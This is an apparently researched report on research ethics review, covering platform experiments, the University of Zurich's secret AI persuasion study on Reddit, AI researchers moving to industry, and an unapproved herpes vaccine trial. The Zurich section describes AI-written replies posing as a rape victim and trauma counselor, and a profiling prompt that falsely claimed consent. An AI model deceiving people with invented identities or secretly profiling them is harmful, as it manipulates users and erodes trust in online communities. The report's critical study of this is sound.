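Facebook announced new rules in October 2014. In *Research at Facebook*, Mike Schroepfer, its chief technology officer, acknowledged that the company should have considered other methods and that Kramer's study would have benefited from review by more senior people. A panel from the company's research, engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams would now look more closely at research that dealt with deeply personal matters such as emotions, focused on particular groups, or involved outside academics. This was a real change for studies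 like Kramer's, but the announcement gave nobody outside the company the power to stop one.

Platforms continued to publish experiments. In the same month as Meyer's article, the dating site OkCupid announced in a blog post that it had told some badly matched people they were a good match, to see how they would get on. In *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties*, Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) reported experiments in which LinkedIn varied the contacts it suggested to more than 20 million people over five years, without asking each of them for consent.

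Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, took a more careful approach when it worked with outside academics on the 2020 US election. It again altered people's feeds to study the effects, but this time with their consent. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) described one of the experiments in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* The experiment included 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users. Some saw posts in chronological order instead of the order that Meta's software would have chosen. After three months, the change had made no significant difference to political polarization.

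In November 2025 Reuters reported on US court filings alleging that Meta shelved a 2020 study after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said the study's method was flawed. If the allegation is true, Meta hid the experiment because of its findings rather than for fear of complaints about consent.

There appears to be no count of platform experiments before and after 2014. A fall in published papers could mean either that companies ran fewer experiments or that they kept more of them secret. The examples show that publication continued after the outrage, but companies may have become more selective about what they released. Kramer wrote after the outcry that the benefits of the paper might not have justified the anxiety it caused. A company researcher could easily conclude from his experience that not publishing is safer.

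### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. An author who finds a reply convincing can award it a "delta", which gives researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion. The Zurich team described how it used the forum in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*

Software first filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions:

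- In the generic condition, the AI models saw only the post.
- In the personalized condition, another model first read up to 100 of the author's recent posts and comments and guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.
- In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the team had trained on comments that had won deltas in the past.

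The system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a model chose the best through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. An account that appeared to belong to a person then posted the winning reply, typically after about 15 minutes.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 AI comments. The researchers excluded posts that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478 for analysis.

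| Condition | Share of comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI's persuasion rates were three to six times the human rate. But the intervals for the personalized and generic conditions overlap almost completely, so there is no good evidence that profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made the AI more persuasive.

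The comparison with humans has weaknesses. More than half the posts dropped out of the analysis, and these may have differed from the rest. The human average also includes hurried comments, whereas each AI reply was selected as the best of 16 candidates. The draft partly addresses this second problem by comparing the AI with individual users. Even among experienced debaters who had won at least 30 deltas, the generic condition ranked in the 96th percentile and the personalized one in the 98th. A delta records that an author was impressed at the time, but not whether the change of mind lasted.

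Some of the AI's success may also have come from lying. *META*, the forum moderators' announcement to members (CMV Mod Team, 2025), gives examples of AI accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counselor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The draft does not separate comments with invented experiences from the others, so the results can't show how persuasive the AI would have been had it argued honestly.

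In their prompt to the model that profiled users, the researchers falsely said that the users had given informed consent, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns," according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

In their message to the moderators, the researchers apologized for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but said that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible. In their draft, they argued that earlier studies had mostly used paid volunteers who knew they were being observed, so it was unclear how well the findings applied to real life. This is a reasonable scientific point, but the moderators said they would have refused permission if the team had asked.

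Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. In the same article, Gilbert, of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. Such a loss of trust would harm the group, and SACHRP noted that most American review boards would not consider harms of that kind.

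### Was the study approved?

The draft stated that the University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers gave the moderators an approval number, 24.04.01. After the moderators went public in April 2025, the university described something weaker. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the study in April 2024, as one of four in a project on using AI to reduce political polarization. (A press article copied in the AI Incident Database says the committee had received notice only "last month", but the approval number fits April 2024.)

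The committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging", according to the university. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible, and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The university added that this advice was not legally binding and that the researchers were responsible for their own project.

The committee's rules help to reconcile these accounts. Under the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), a project leader can ask the committee for an opinion, which may be positive, negative, or positive on certain conditions. According to the *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018), Swiss law requires an official commission to approve research on diseases and the human body, but not other studies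 of people. The university offers its own review of those other studies, partly because funders and publishers often demand one.

The researchers most likely received a positive opinion, perhaps with conditions, and called it approval. The university has not published the opinion, so it is unclear whether the three pieces of advice were formal conditions. Either way, the team did not follow the advice about the platform's rules. A reader who saw the word "approved" would have wrongly assumed that the committee was satisfied with the experiment as the researchers carried it out.

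According to the CMV Mod Team, the committee had authorized arguments based on people's values, but the researchers later switched to personalized and specially trained replies without consulting it again. The researchers had cited a rule that group applications, which cover several related studies, need not include every detail in advance.

That rule may have made a second review unnecessary. Under the 2020 rules, researchers should report a change if they can no longer clearly answer "no" to an ethics checklist question they had previously answered "no". Researchers who already planned to deceive people and include them without their knowledge would have answered "yes" to both questions from the start. They could then make the study more intrusive without changing any of their answers.

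A committee with binding powers might not have caught the worst part of the experiment, the AI pretending to be a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, gave her conditions for research without advance consent. The risk should be low, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should outweigh the downsides. Researchers should tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, as for research in a school, and that requirement would have stopped the experiment on this forum. But she acknowledged that she might not have foreseen the AI's false identities.

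### What Zurich's review became

The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. At first it opposed any attempt to block publication, telling the moderators that the study offered important insights and carried minimal risks. After the story spread and Reddit announced that it would make legal demands, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish. Their draft was already public, and Retraction Watch posted a copy when the researchers withdrew access to the original. A data protection commissioner told SWI swissinfo.ch that she was concerned about the profiling of users, but had yet to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals.

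The university also promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before experiments. The clearest sign of this is a new question in its *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), a form that researchers complete to decide whether to apply to the committee. The question is whether there are concerns that the study would conflict with the norms of a platform or community its participants belong to. According to the notes, such research often requires working with the community's representatives.

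But according to the notes, researchers need not follow every local rule, as long as they carefully weigh and justify any departure. This falls short of what the university promised. The Reddit team also believed it had a good justification for breaking the rules, so it might simply have written that justification down in answer to the new question. A committee that read such an answer could object in advance, but its opinion would still be advisory.

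In another respect, the form may have become weaker. The Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences Ethics Committee's *Checklist to Self-Assess Studies Concerning Their Ethical Safety* (2022), which seems to be an earlier version because its wording is nearly identical, had no question about platforms. But it required an application if the researcher answered "yes" to any of the first 11 questions, whereas the 2026 form only recommends one. The German version, the Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2022), called the outcome approval. The 2026 form calls it registration, which is a more accurate name for a non-binding opinion. The faculty could have made these changes at any time in those four years, so the Reddit affair may not be the reason.

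The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), guidance that appeared five months after the scandal, also still allows group applications, which let researchers register methods for studies they have not yet fully planned. But it requires them to tell participants about any deception immediately after collecting the data. In the Reddit experiment, the researchers told the moderators, who told the users a month later.

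There is no sign that stricter review at Zurich has driven persuasion research to companies or other countries. Outsiders would find it hard to check what happened to this team, because the university declined to name its members.

### Studying persuasion without deceiving a forum

The moderators contrasted the Zurich experiment with research by OpenAI, which had tested its models on downloaded posts from the same forum, so no member unknowingly argued with an AI. According to the *o3-mini System Card* (2025), OpenAI asked its models to write persuasive replies to the posts, and human evaluators rated both these and the replies people had originally written. The models scored better than roughly 80–90% of the human replies.

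The company used the safer design although no outside committee required it to, but safety may not have been the reason. With downloaded posts, a company can quickly test each new model on the same material, which it cannot do on a live forum. The test is less realistic than the Zurich experiment, because its evaluators judged how persuasive a reply seemed, whereas the Zurich team measured the reactions of the people the replies were meant to persuade.

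The people who wrote the downloaded posts had not individually agreed to OpenAI's test either. Universities often use such data with little review. A 2021 study cited in Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* found that only 13.9% of the papers it examined that used Reddit data mentioned an IRB or something similar. A university could therefore have run much the same test, probably without a lengthy review.

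Experiments with volunteers can measure changes of opinion directly. The largest is probably reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), who worked with the UK government's AI Security Institute. They recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with 19 AI models about political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalization had much less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The study's finding on personalization was similar to that of the Zurich experiment, but it drew on about 160 times as many observations and did not involve secretly profiling anyone.

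Other studies with consenting participants give a more varied picture. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, arranged debates involving 900 people and found that GPT-4 was more persuasive when it had personal information about its opponents. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, had more than 2,000 Americans talk with an AI about the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found larger effects.

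Consent does not guarantee sound results. The Zurich team cited an earlier study as evidence that AI can durably change beliefs. That study used conversations with volunteers who believed in conspiracy theories. *Science* later flagged the paper because of problems with its methods, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The study's researchers had reported the issue themselves and said a new analysis gave similar results.

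Volunteers know they are in a study, so these experiments can't fully reproduce what happens when people meet a disguised AI on a forum. Researchers could come closer by asking people to join a long study in which some replies may come from AI, without saying which. The r/changemyview moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first, although their ban on undisclosed AI would have ruled out the Zurich design. A strict consent rule would therefore keep researchers from learning some things, but probably not much that matters for policy.

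The volunteer studies show that research on AI persuasion can continue openly without moving to a less reviewed setting. They are weaker evidence that scrutiny changed how researchers work, because experiments with paid volunteers were common before the Reddit scandal, and Salvi and colleagues had released a first version of their study in 2024. Facebook's experiments are better evidence of such a change, because the company altered users' feeds without asking them in 2012 but, after years of criticism, asked for their consent in 2020.

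## AI researchers moving from universities to companies

The share of AI researchers in the United States who work in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, according to Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. A company usually needs no outside approval for research it funds itself, so a growing share of the field works where no ethics board has to see its projects. But researchers had strong reasons to move that had nothing to do with review, chiefly pay and computing power. In what appears to be the only survey to ask AI researchers about ethics review as an obstacle, they rated it a minor one.

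### 42,000 researchers in Census records

In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) measured how researchers moved between universities and industry, and described a growing concern that a "brain drain" could limit what society gains from AI. Much of the research on the subject relied on surveys or publication records. Publication records don't show what researchers do if they stop publishing after joining a company, which is when that information would be most useful.

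Akcigit and colleagues avoided this problem by linking papers to US Census Bureau data on jobs and pay, which come from state unemployment insurance records. They took each author's name and institution from Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers, and searched Census records for people with that name who lived within about 50 miles of the institution. This often produced several candidates. The economists then found the institution in the Census Bureau's register of employers and kept the candidate who had held a job there within two years of the paper's publication.

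The method worked for 63% of the paper-author pairs. The economists counted someone as an AI researcher if the person had published more in AI and related topics than in any other field. They followed the jobs and earnings of the resulting 42,000 people from 2001 to 2021.

"Industry" in this study means almost any employer other than a university or college, so it includes hospitals, where research on patients often needs a review board's approval. Researchers over 45 who left universities often went into health care. Younger ones mostly joined technology companies or firms that provide professional and scientific services. The younger researchers' moves matter more for the question of review.

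### Pay and the timing of the moves

The table shows earnings at the 99th percentile, the level that only 1% of AI researchers exceeded, in 2015 dollars.

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Difference | $294,000 | About $1.5 million |

The gap grew by about 400%, compared with 75% among scientists in general. It is probably wider than the table shows, because the industry figures leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains. Offers since 2021 have been larger. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher.

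Top industry pay began to climb steeply in the early 2010s. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network called AlexNet, and the next year all three joined Google. Over the 2010s and into the early 2020s, the share of university AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. About 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

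After 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, the share of young university researchers who left each year for large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. The share who left for other firms stayed at 2.6%. Some of the rise may reflect the definition of "long-established", which requires a firm to be at least 20 years old. Google, founded in 1998, reached that age in 2018.

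Avoiding review doesn't seem to explain this pattern. Small companies normally need no more outside approval than large ones, so researchers who wanted to avoid ethics boards could have gone to either. The large firms had more data, computing power and money.

The dates of rule changes also don't fit well with the idea that strict review pushed AI researchers into companies. Universities did not have to comply with the revised Common Rule until 2019, and most AI research needed little or no review under either version.

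Job records don't include people's reasons for leaving, so none of this proves that pay caused the moves. Akcigit and colleagues infer the causes largely from timing. They discuss pay, commercial opportunities and the cost of computing, but not ethics review.

### Accepted and rejected authors

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) tested whether companies were drawing people away from universities. It combined publication records with online professional profiles to follow the careers of about 150,000 computer scientists. Around 61% of those who completed a PhD in 2005 worked in academia three years later, compared with 47% of the class of 2020. Over the same period, the share working at six big technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5% to 11%.

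People with more AI papers were especially likely to join these six firms. The firms may have sought out good AI researchers, or people who already wanted such jobs may have chosen to work on AI. To separate these explanations, the economists used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Reviewers score each paper from 1 to 10. The conference accepted more than 80% of papers with an average score above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. For papers in between, the outcome depended partly on luck.

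About 18,000 authors in the data submitted to ICLR for the first time between 2017 and 2020. The accepted authors were not just luckier than the rejected ones, since their papers had much better scores on average. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore gave each rejected author a weight:

Weight = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the estimated probability of acceptance for someone with that author's review scores, background, publications and job history. A rejected author with a 75% chance of acceptance gets a weight of 3, and one with a 25% chance gets a weight of 1/3. This weighting makes the rejected group closely resemble the accepted group. The economists then used difference-in-differences to compare how many people in each group moved to a top firm.

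Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by 2–6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The effect was largest among students and postdocs, at about 9 points in the third year, but for women in this group, acceptance mainly increased the chance of getting a tenure-track university job. Accepted papers still had slightly better average scores after the weighting, so the estimates may be a little too high.

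Getting a paper into ICLR does not change how much ethics review its author faces at a university, so the extra moves to companies among accepted authors are good evidence that companies were attracting researchers. Review may also have driven some researchers out, because the comparison would miss anything that affected accepted and rejected authors equally.

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. According to Schneier and Sanders, the study's model implies that a highly cited researcher about five years into a career was 100 times more likely to leave for industry the next year than a ten-year veteran with average citations. Recruiters single out young or highly cited people in a way that ethics rules do not.

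### Computing power

A university that matched industry salaries would still struggle to match industry's computing power. Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025 (91.6%), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. Universities built one on their own and five in partnership with companies. Industry's models also used the most computing power in training.

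The count comes from Epoch AI, a research group that selects models by hand, for reasons such as state-of-the-art results or many citations. This probably favors expensive models, so the count reflects who builds leading systems, not who does AI research in general. In Akcigit and colleagues' data, industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32% over about two decades.

Akcigit and colleagues argue that few universities can meet the fixed costs of training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general capability. Someone who wants to train one therefore has a strong reason to join a company, and would still have that reason if every university abolished its ethics board.

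The number of new AI PhDs joining companies has recently stopped growing. New AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and all the growth went to academia, according to Stanford HAI's chapter on education. Industry hired about 63% of the 2024 graduates, down from a peak of 77% in 2022, according to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*. These figures suggest that companies hired about as many new PhDs in 2024 as in 2022, but from a larger pool.

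The Common Rule did not change during those two years, so lighter federal review cannot explain why more graduates stayed in academia. Slower growth in company hiring is a more likely reason.

### How AI researchers rate ethics review as an obstacle

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers who work on AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly from attendees of a conference on the subject. They asked respondents how much various obstacles had affected their ability to do research with human participants, such as interviews and experiments. The table gives the average answers, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). "Technical" researchers are those who mainly train, test or analyze models.

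| Obstacle | All respondents | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators or advisors | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Complying with ethics rules or other policies | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Ethics compliance was one of the lowest-rated obstacles, about level with worries about publication or careers. Technical researchers rated it higher than any other group did. Psychologists, social scientists and others who study how people and AI interact gave it 0.67, although they do far more research with human participants. The process may look hardest to people with little practice in it. If so, better guidance would help them more than weaker rules.

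The low score may also understate the burden of ethics approval, because respondents may have counted the wait under "lack of time". One interviewee said ethics approval could interrupt a project. But human studies are slow and expensive for other reasons too, especially recruiting participants. After losing a grant, one researcher dropped a study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000.

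Some researchers who find human studies too slow change their methods instead of their employer. An interviewee described a colleague who ran large studies with people and wanted to go back to building benchmarks, which are automated tests of AI models. A benchmark can take a few months and normally needs no IRB approval. If review caused such a change, it would count as abandonment, not displacement. This colleague's reason was how long the studies took, and ethics review may have accounted for only a small part of that time.

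We can't tell from the survey how many people have left universities because of review. Of the 93 respondents, 66 worked or studied at universities and only seven worked in industry, so the survey would have missed most people who had moved to companies because of review. Bo and colleagues asked about obstacles to research, not reasons for changing jobs. They also asked only about human studies, and a researcher who rarely deals with an IRB might react very differently to a rule that required approval to train or test a model.

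According to Bo and colleagues, the lack of formal ethics review in companies and non-profits makes it harder to do human studies there, particularly risky ones. They base this on interviews with one person in industry and two at non-profits. One of them, a policy manager at a non-profit research organization, deals with the problem by funding fellowships for university students. Bo and colleagues link this to the view that human research belongs at universities because they offer ethical oversight and neutrality.

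In these interviews, the lack of review is a reason to move research into universities. An ethics board can help researchers as well as participants, because a journal may require its approval and it can share responsibility for a difficult decision. Three interviews are too few to show how common this motive is, but they are evidence that researchers don't always prefer a place without review.

### When review could become a cause

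The current review rules cover too little AI research to drive many researchers out of universities. A rule requiring approval to train powerful models or test dangerous capabilities would cover far more, and it would affect technical researchers, who already find ethics compliance harder than others do.

The burden of strict review would also have to be large compared with researchers' existing reasons to leave or stay. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers who moved to industry earned 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities, relative to what each group had earned before. Researchers do accept lower pay for better working conditions. Schneier and Sanders cite evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbid it. If strict review bothered researchers as much as a ban on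 publishing, they might give up roughly a fifth of their pay to avoid it.

Strict review would make little difference to someone who had no offer from a company or was about to leave anyway. It could persuade a professor to leave if they had only narrowly turned an offer down. The effect would therefore probably be concentrated among young, highly cited researchers, because companies want them most. A company that restricts publication would attract them less, since they would be exchanging strict review for limits on what they could publish.

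A professor with a second job at a company could move a restricted project there without resigning from the university. Between 2017 and 2021, 11.5% of university AI researchers held more than one job, up from 9.9% in earlier years, and the data leave out much consulting work. Two institutions could also divide the work, as when Facebook ran its experiment on emotions and a Cornell professor helped analyze the results.

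These routes would be less useful if review applied to companies too. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (Kirkham, 2022) proposes a special review of industry-related research by a body independent of both universities and industry. The review would consider wider social effects as well as risks to participants. Kirkham offers no evidence on how researchers would respond, but reviewing the company side of a partnership would remove one reason to shift work there.

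If a government imposed strict review only on universities, linked Census records could help measure the effect. An analyst could use difference-in-differences to compare departures from affected and unaffected universities. These records don't depend on publications, so the analyst could still follow people who stopped publishing. But the records would show only that people had moved, not whether they had taken the restricted projects with them.

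### What the public loses when researchers move

Researchers who join companies publish much less, whatever their reason for leaving. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years later, those in industry were publishing about 64% fewer papers a year than expected from this comparison, and obtaining more than six times as many patents. Patents are public, but they describe inventions a company wants to protect, so they are a poor source of information about failed tests or possible harms.

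Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar drop when they compared people who joined the six big firms with people who took tenure-track jobs. After five years, those at the firms were publishing 46% fewer AI papers and 65% fewer papers in other areas of computer science. The economists calculate that the public is missing about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year as a result. They present these numbers cautiously because some researchers may have published unusually fast before moving in order to impress an employer, which would exaggerate the later drop.

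The losses include work that can reveal problems with companies' products. Publications fell in robotics, computer security and software engineering, the field that develops methods for testing complex programs. Miserocchi and colleagues worry that fewer independent researchers will be left to check whether robots in hospitals are safe or whether AI-related code works properly. Their concern is a reasonable inference rather than a finding, because they counted papers by subject and didn't count such checks. Some of the same research may continue inside companies, where outsiders can't see it.

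Companies still publish some of the field's most influential work, including the transformer paper. Counting only work with at least one citation, Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who moved to top firms became relatively more likely to produce highly cited AI papers. But these researchers also became about 10 percentage points less likely to produce any cited work. Using different data, Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) found that the novelty and impact of researchers' work tended to decline after a move. It is unsettled whether the papers that remain are better or worse, but there are clearly fewer of them.

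The papers that companies publish often leave out information that others need to check them. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for only four, according to Stanford HAI. Without the code, outside researchers have more trouble reproducing results or testing a company's safety claims.

A company can also try to stop its employees from publishing at all. Kirkham gives the example of Timnit Gebru, then an AI ethics researcher at Google. The company told Gebru and several co-authors to withdraw a paper they had submitted to a conference, ostensibly because of its quality, which a conference's own reviewers normally judge. The conference published the paper in March 2021, after Gebru had left Google, but an employee who wanted to stay might have withdrawn it.

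## Researchers who work outside any institution

Google had some power over Timnit Gebru's paper because it employed her. Nobody has that kind of power over a person who pays for a project privately and has no employer. The law still applies to someone working alone, but officials may not learn of a breach until the work is over, if at all.

William Halford's herpes vaccine experiments are a well-documented example, although he was a tenured microbiologist at the Southern Illinois University (SIU) School of Medicine. He tested his vaccine on people as if he were unaffiliated.

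### Injections in hotel rooms

Halford's vaccine contained a live, weakened form of HSV-2, the virus that causes most genital herpes. Many scientists thought a live herpes vaccine was too dangerous, and companies were testing vaccines made from single pieces of the virus. Halford had some reason to disagree. According to BioWorld's *Antigenic breadth key to herpes efforts RVx keeps live vaccine faith*, 114 of 115 mice given a live vaccine in his laboratory survived a large dose of HSV-2, compared with three of 45 given a single-protein vaccine.

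In February 2011 doctors diagnosed Halford with nasal cancer. He then injected himself with the vaccine more than two dozen times and also injected three relatives. Illinois Times reports that he apparently tested it on at least 15 people besides himself between 2011 and 2014, according to information the university gave federal officials.

According to Kaiser Health News' *Years Before Heading Offshore, Herpes Researcher Experimented On People In U.S.*, at least eight people who had herpes received injections of Halford's vaccine in 2013, in two hotels a short drive from his laboratory. Halford was not a physician, and he did not obtain written consent. He varied the dose and the number of shots. He emailed one participant that it would be "suicide" to become too public about his methods. A man from Texas who had only HSV-1, the type that usually causes cold sores, developed a burning rash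 and a blister after his second shot. Experts who reviewed his medical details thought the vaccine might have given him a second type of herpes.

### The trial on St Kitts

Halford and Agustín Fernández, a filmmaker, founded the company Rational Vaccines in 2015, though the university dates it to 2012. They raised about $700,000 for a trial on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. Between April and August 2016, 20 people with herpes, most of them American, flew there for injections, which Halford gave in a house. The plan was for each person to receive three. Neither the FDA nor an IRB oversaw the trial.

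These participants did sign consent forms. *Senator Demands Answers After Rogue Vaccine Research Compromises Patient Safety* (Davio, 2018) quotes a passage in which Halford and his partners criticized the FDA's "one-size-fits-all approach". The forms also disclosed that the vaccine did not meet normal manufacturing standards.

Halford told BioWorld that all 17 people who completed the course found the vaccine better than antiviral drugs and had, on average, about a third as many days with symptoms. But he had no control group and relied on what participants reported. His results also leave out the three people who did not finish, and some of the worst complaints came from that group. Kaiser Health News' *Desperate Quest For Herpes Cure Launched ‘Rogue’ Trial* describes a web developer who stopped after one dose, with ringing in his ears and slurred speech that he said had persisted. A woman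 from Colorado had a 30-day outbreak after her second shot, and Halford removed her from the trial. A third participant took all three shots and said his outbreaks continued.

Another participant, Richard Mancuso, told Illinois Times that his outbreaks had fallen from at least 25 a year to three or four. The trial had no control group, so nobody can tell whether the vaccine caused the improvements or the harm. Halford had promised to follow participants for a year but stopped sending questionnaires to two who had left the trial. A journal rejected his paper in December 2016, and he died the following June.

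### How regulators, the university and the courts responded

An FDA spokeswoman told Kaiser Health News that the agency had no jurisdiction over foreign trials that did not seek its approval. It would have jurisdiction if someone had exported the unapproved vaccine from the United States or injected it there. Halford had told Fernández that he made the vaccine abroad, but not where. The FDA opened a criminal investigation, which had led to no charges when Illinois Times reported on the case more than four years later.

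St Kitts had its own rules, and the company ignored those too. The country's health ministry said nobody had contacted it about the trial. A former chief medical officer told Scientific American that researchers could not work there without notifying the government or going to an IRB. The government announced an investigation but does not appear to have published any findings.

SIU School of Medicine (2017) maintained that it had no reason to weigh in on a trial run by an independent company. This defense was weak because the university shared a patent on the vaccine and its IRB's policies covered research by faculty members. In a memo to federal agencies the same month, the university acknowledged that Halford had "willfully and intentionally" studied human subjects without the board's approval, according to Kaiser Health News' *University Was Tipped Off To Possible Unauthorized Trials Of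 Herpes Vaccine*.

OHRP, the federal office that oversees IRBs, decided in September 2022 not to sanction the university. An OHRP official wrote that it was "far from clear" that the office could show SIU was responsible for the 2011–2014 experiments. SIU introduced more ethics training and a confidential hotline, but its lawyer pointed out that such measures can do little about a scientist who hides what he is doing. Three participants sued Rational Vaccines in 2018, and their case was still pending more than four years later.

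In October 2017 Rational Vaccines promised to run future trials to international standards. By the time of the Illinois Times report it had raised $42 million, including $5 million that Peter Thiel's firm invested after the St Kitts trial. According to the Herpes Viruses Association's *Update on RVx*, the vaccine was still unapproved in February 2026, but patients could buy three injections for $9,000 in Honduras or €12,000 in Munich. The Honduran clinic's announcement, *Three-phase treatment offers patients with HSV infections an alternative* (GARM Clinic, 2026), does not name the vaccine but describes a herpes treatment given to "hundreds of patients over 13 years". If this is the same product, many more people have received it than took part in Halford's known experiments.

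### How far Halford wanted to escape review

Halford openly said he wanted to avoid the FDA. *Bypassing an IRB Review, Researchers Held Herpes Vaccine Trial on an Island* (Young, 2017) quotes a July 2016 blog post in which Halford proposed going to "the other 95 percent of the world not under the FDA's thumb". He told BioWorld that he had talked to the agency for ten years and that it would not budge.

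He had two other motives. NIH had refused to fund his idea for a decade, and lighter review would not have given him the money. He also expected to die before the vaccine could reach a trial by the usual route, so even a delay that most scientists would accept was too long for him.

It is less clear that he was avoiding ethics committees. Kaiser Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules* reports that he went abroad after failing to secure an IRB, but not which boards he approached, if any. SIU said he never brought the trial to its board. Brenda Curtis, an IRB member at the University of Pennsylvania, told Young that Halford could have found someone to approve his protocol. That seems optimistic, because the vaccine was a live virus that a non-physician had made at an undisclosed location.

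The St Kitts trial is still one of the clearest examples of displacement in any field. Halford took the same vaccine abroad and said at the time that the FDA was a reason. The trial was also more dangerous than an ordinary American one, where doctors would have monitored the participants and an outside board could have stopped the injections. But Halford had already broken the rules in Illinois, so strict review first led him to work in secret and only later to go overseas. He was also dying and convinced that he had a cure, which is true of few researchers.

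### What one person can do with AI

An AI researcher may need only a computer and a modest amount of money, whereas Halford needed a virus, a laboratory and people willing to take injections. *Open-weight* models are trained models that anyone can download, run privately, retrain, or strip of their tendency to refuse harmful requests. In August 2025 OpenAI released one such model, gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. That October Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published nanochat, a program that trains a small chatbot from scratch in about four hours on rented chips, for about $100.

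A $100 chatbot is too weak to be dangerous, and a person working alone cannot afford to train a frontier model. But retraining or testing an existing model costs far less than building one. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, can also write code, run experiments and collect results, so one person can attempt work that used to require a team.

Some risky studies depend little on an institution. For its experiment on Reddit, a University of Zurich team used commercial AI models, public posts and some Reddit accounts, all of which a private person could obtain. A private person would have had no ethics committee to consult and no employer to issue a warning afterward.

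There appears to be no reliable count of independent AI researchers, including those who work on safety. The Census study of AI researchers would have missed many of them, because it identified people by matching authors to their employers.

### Model providers and conferences

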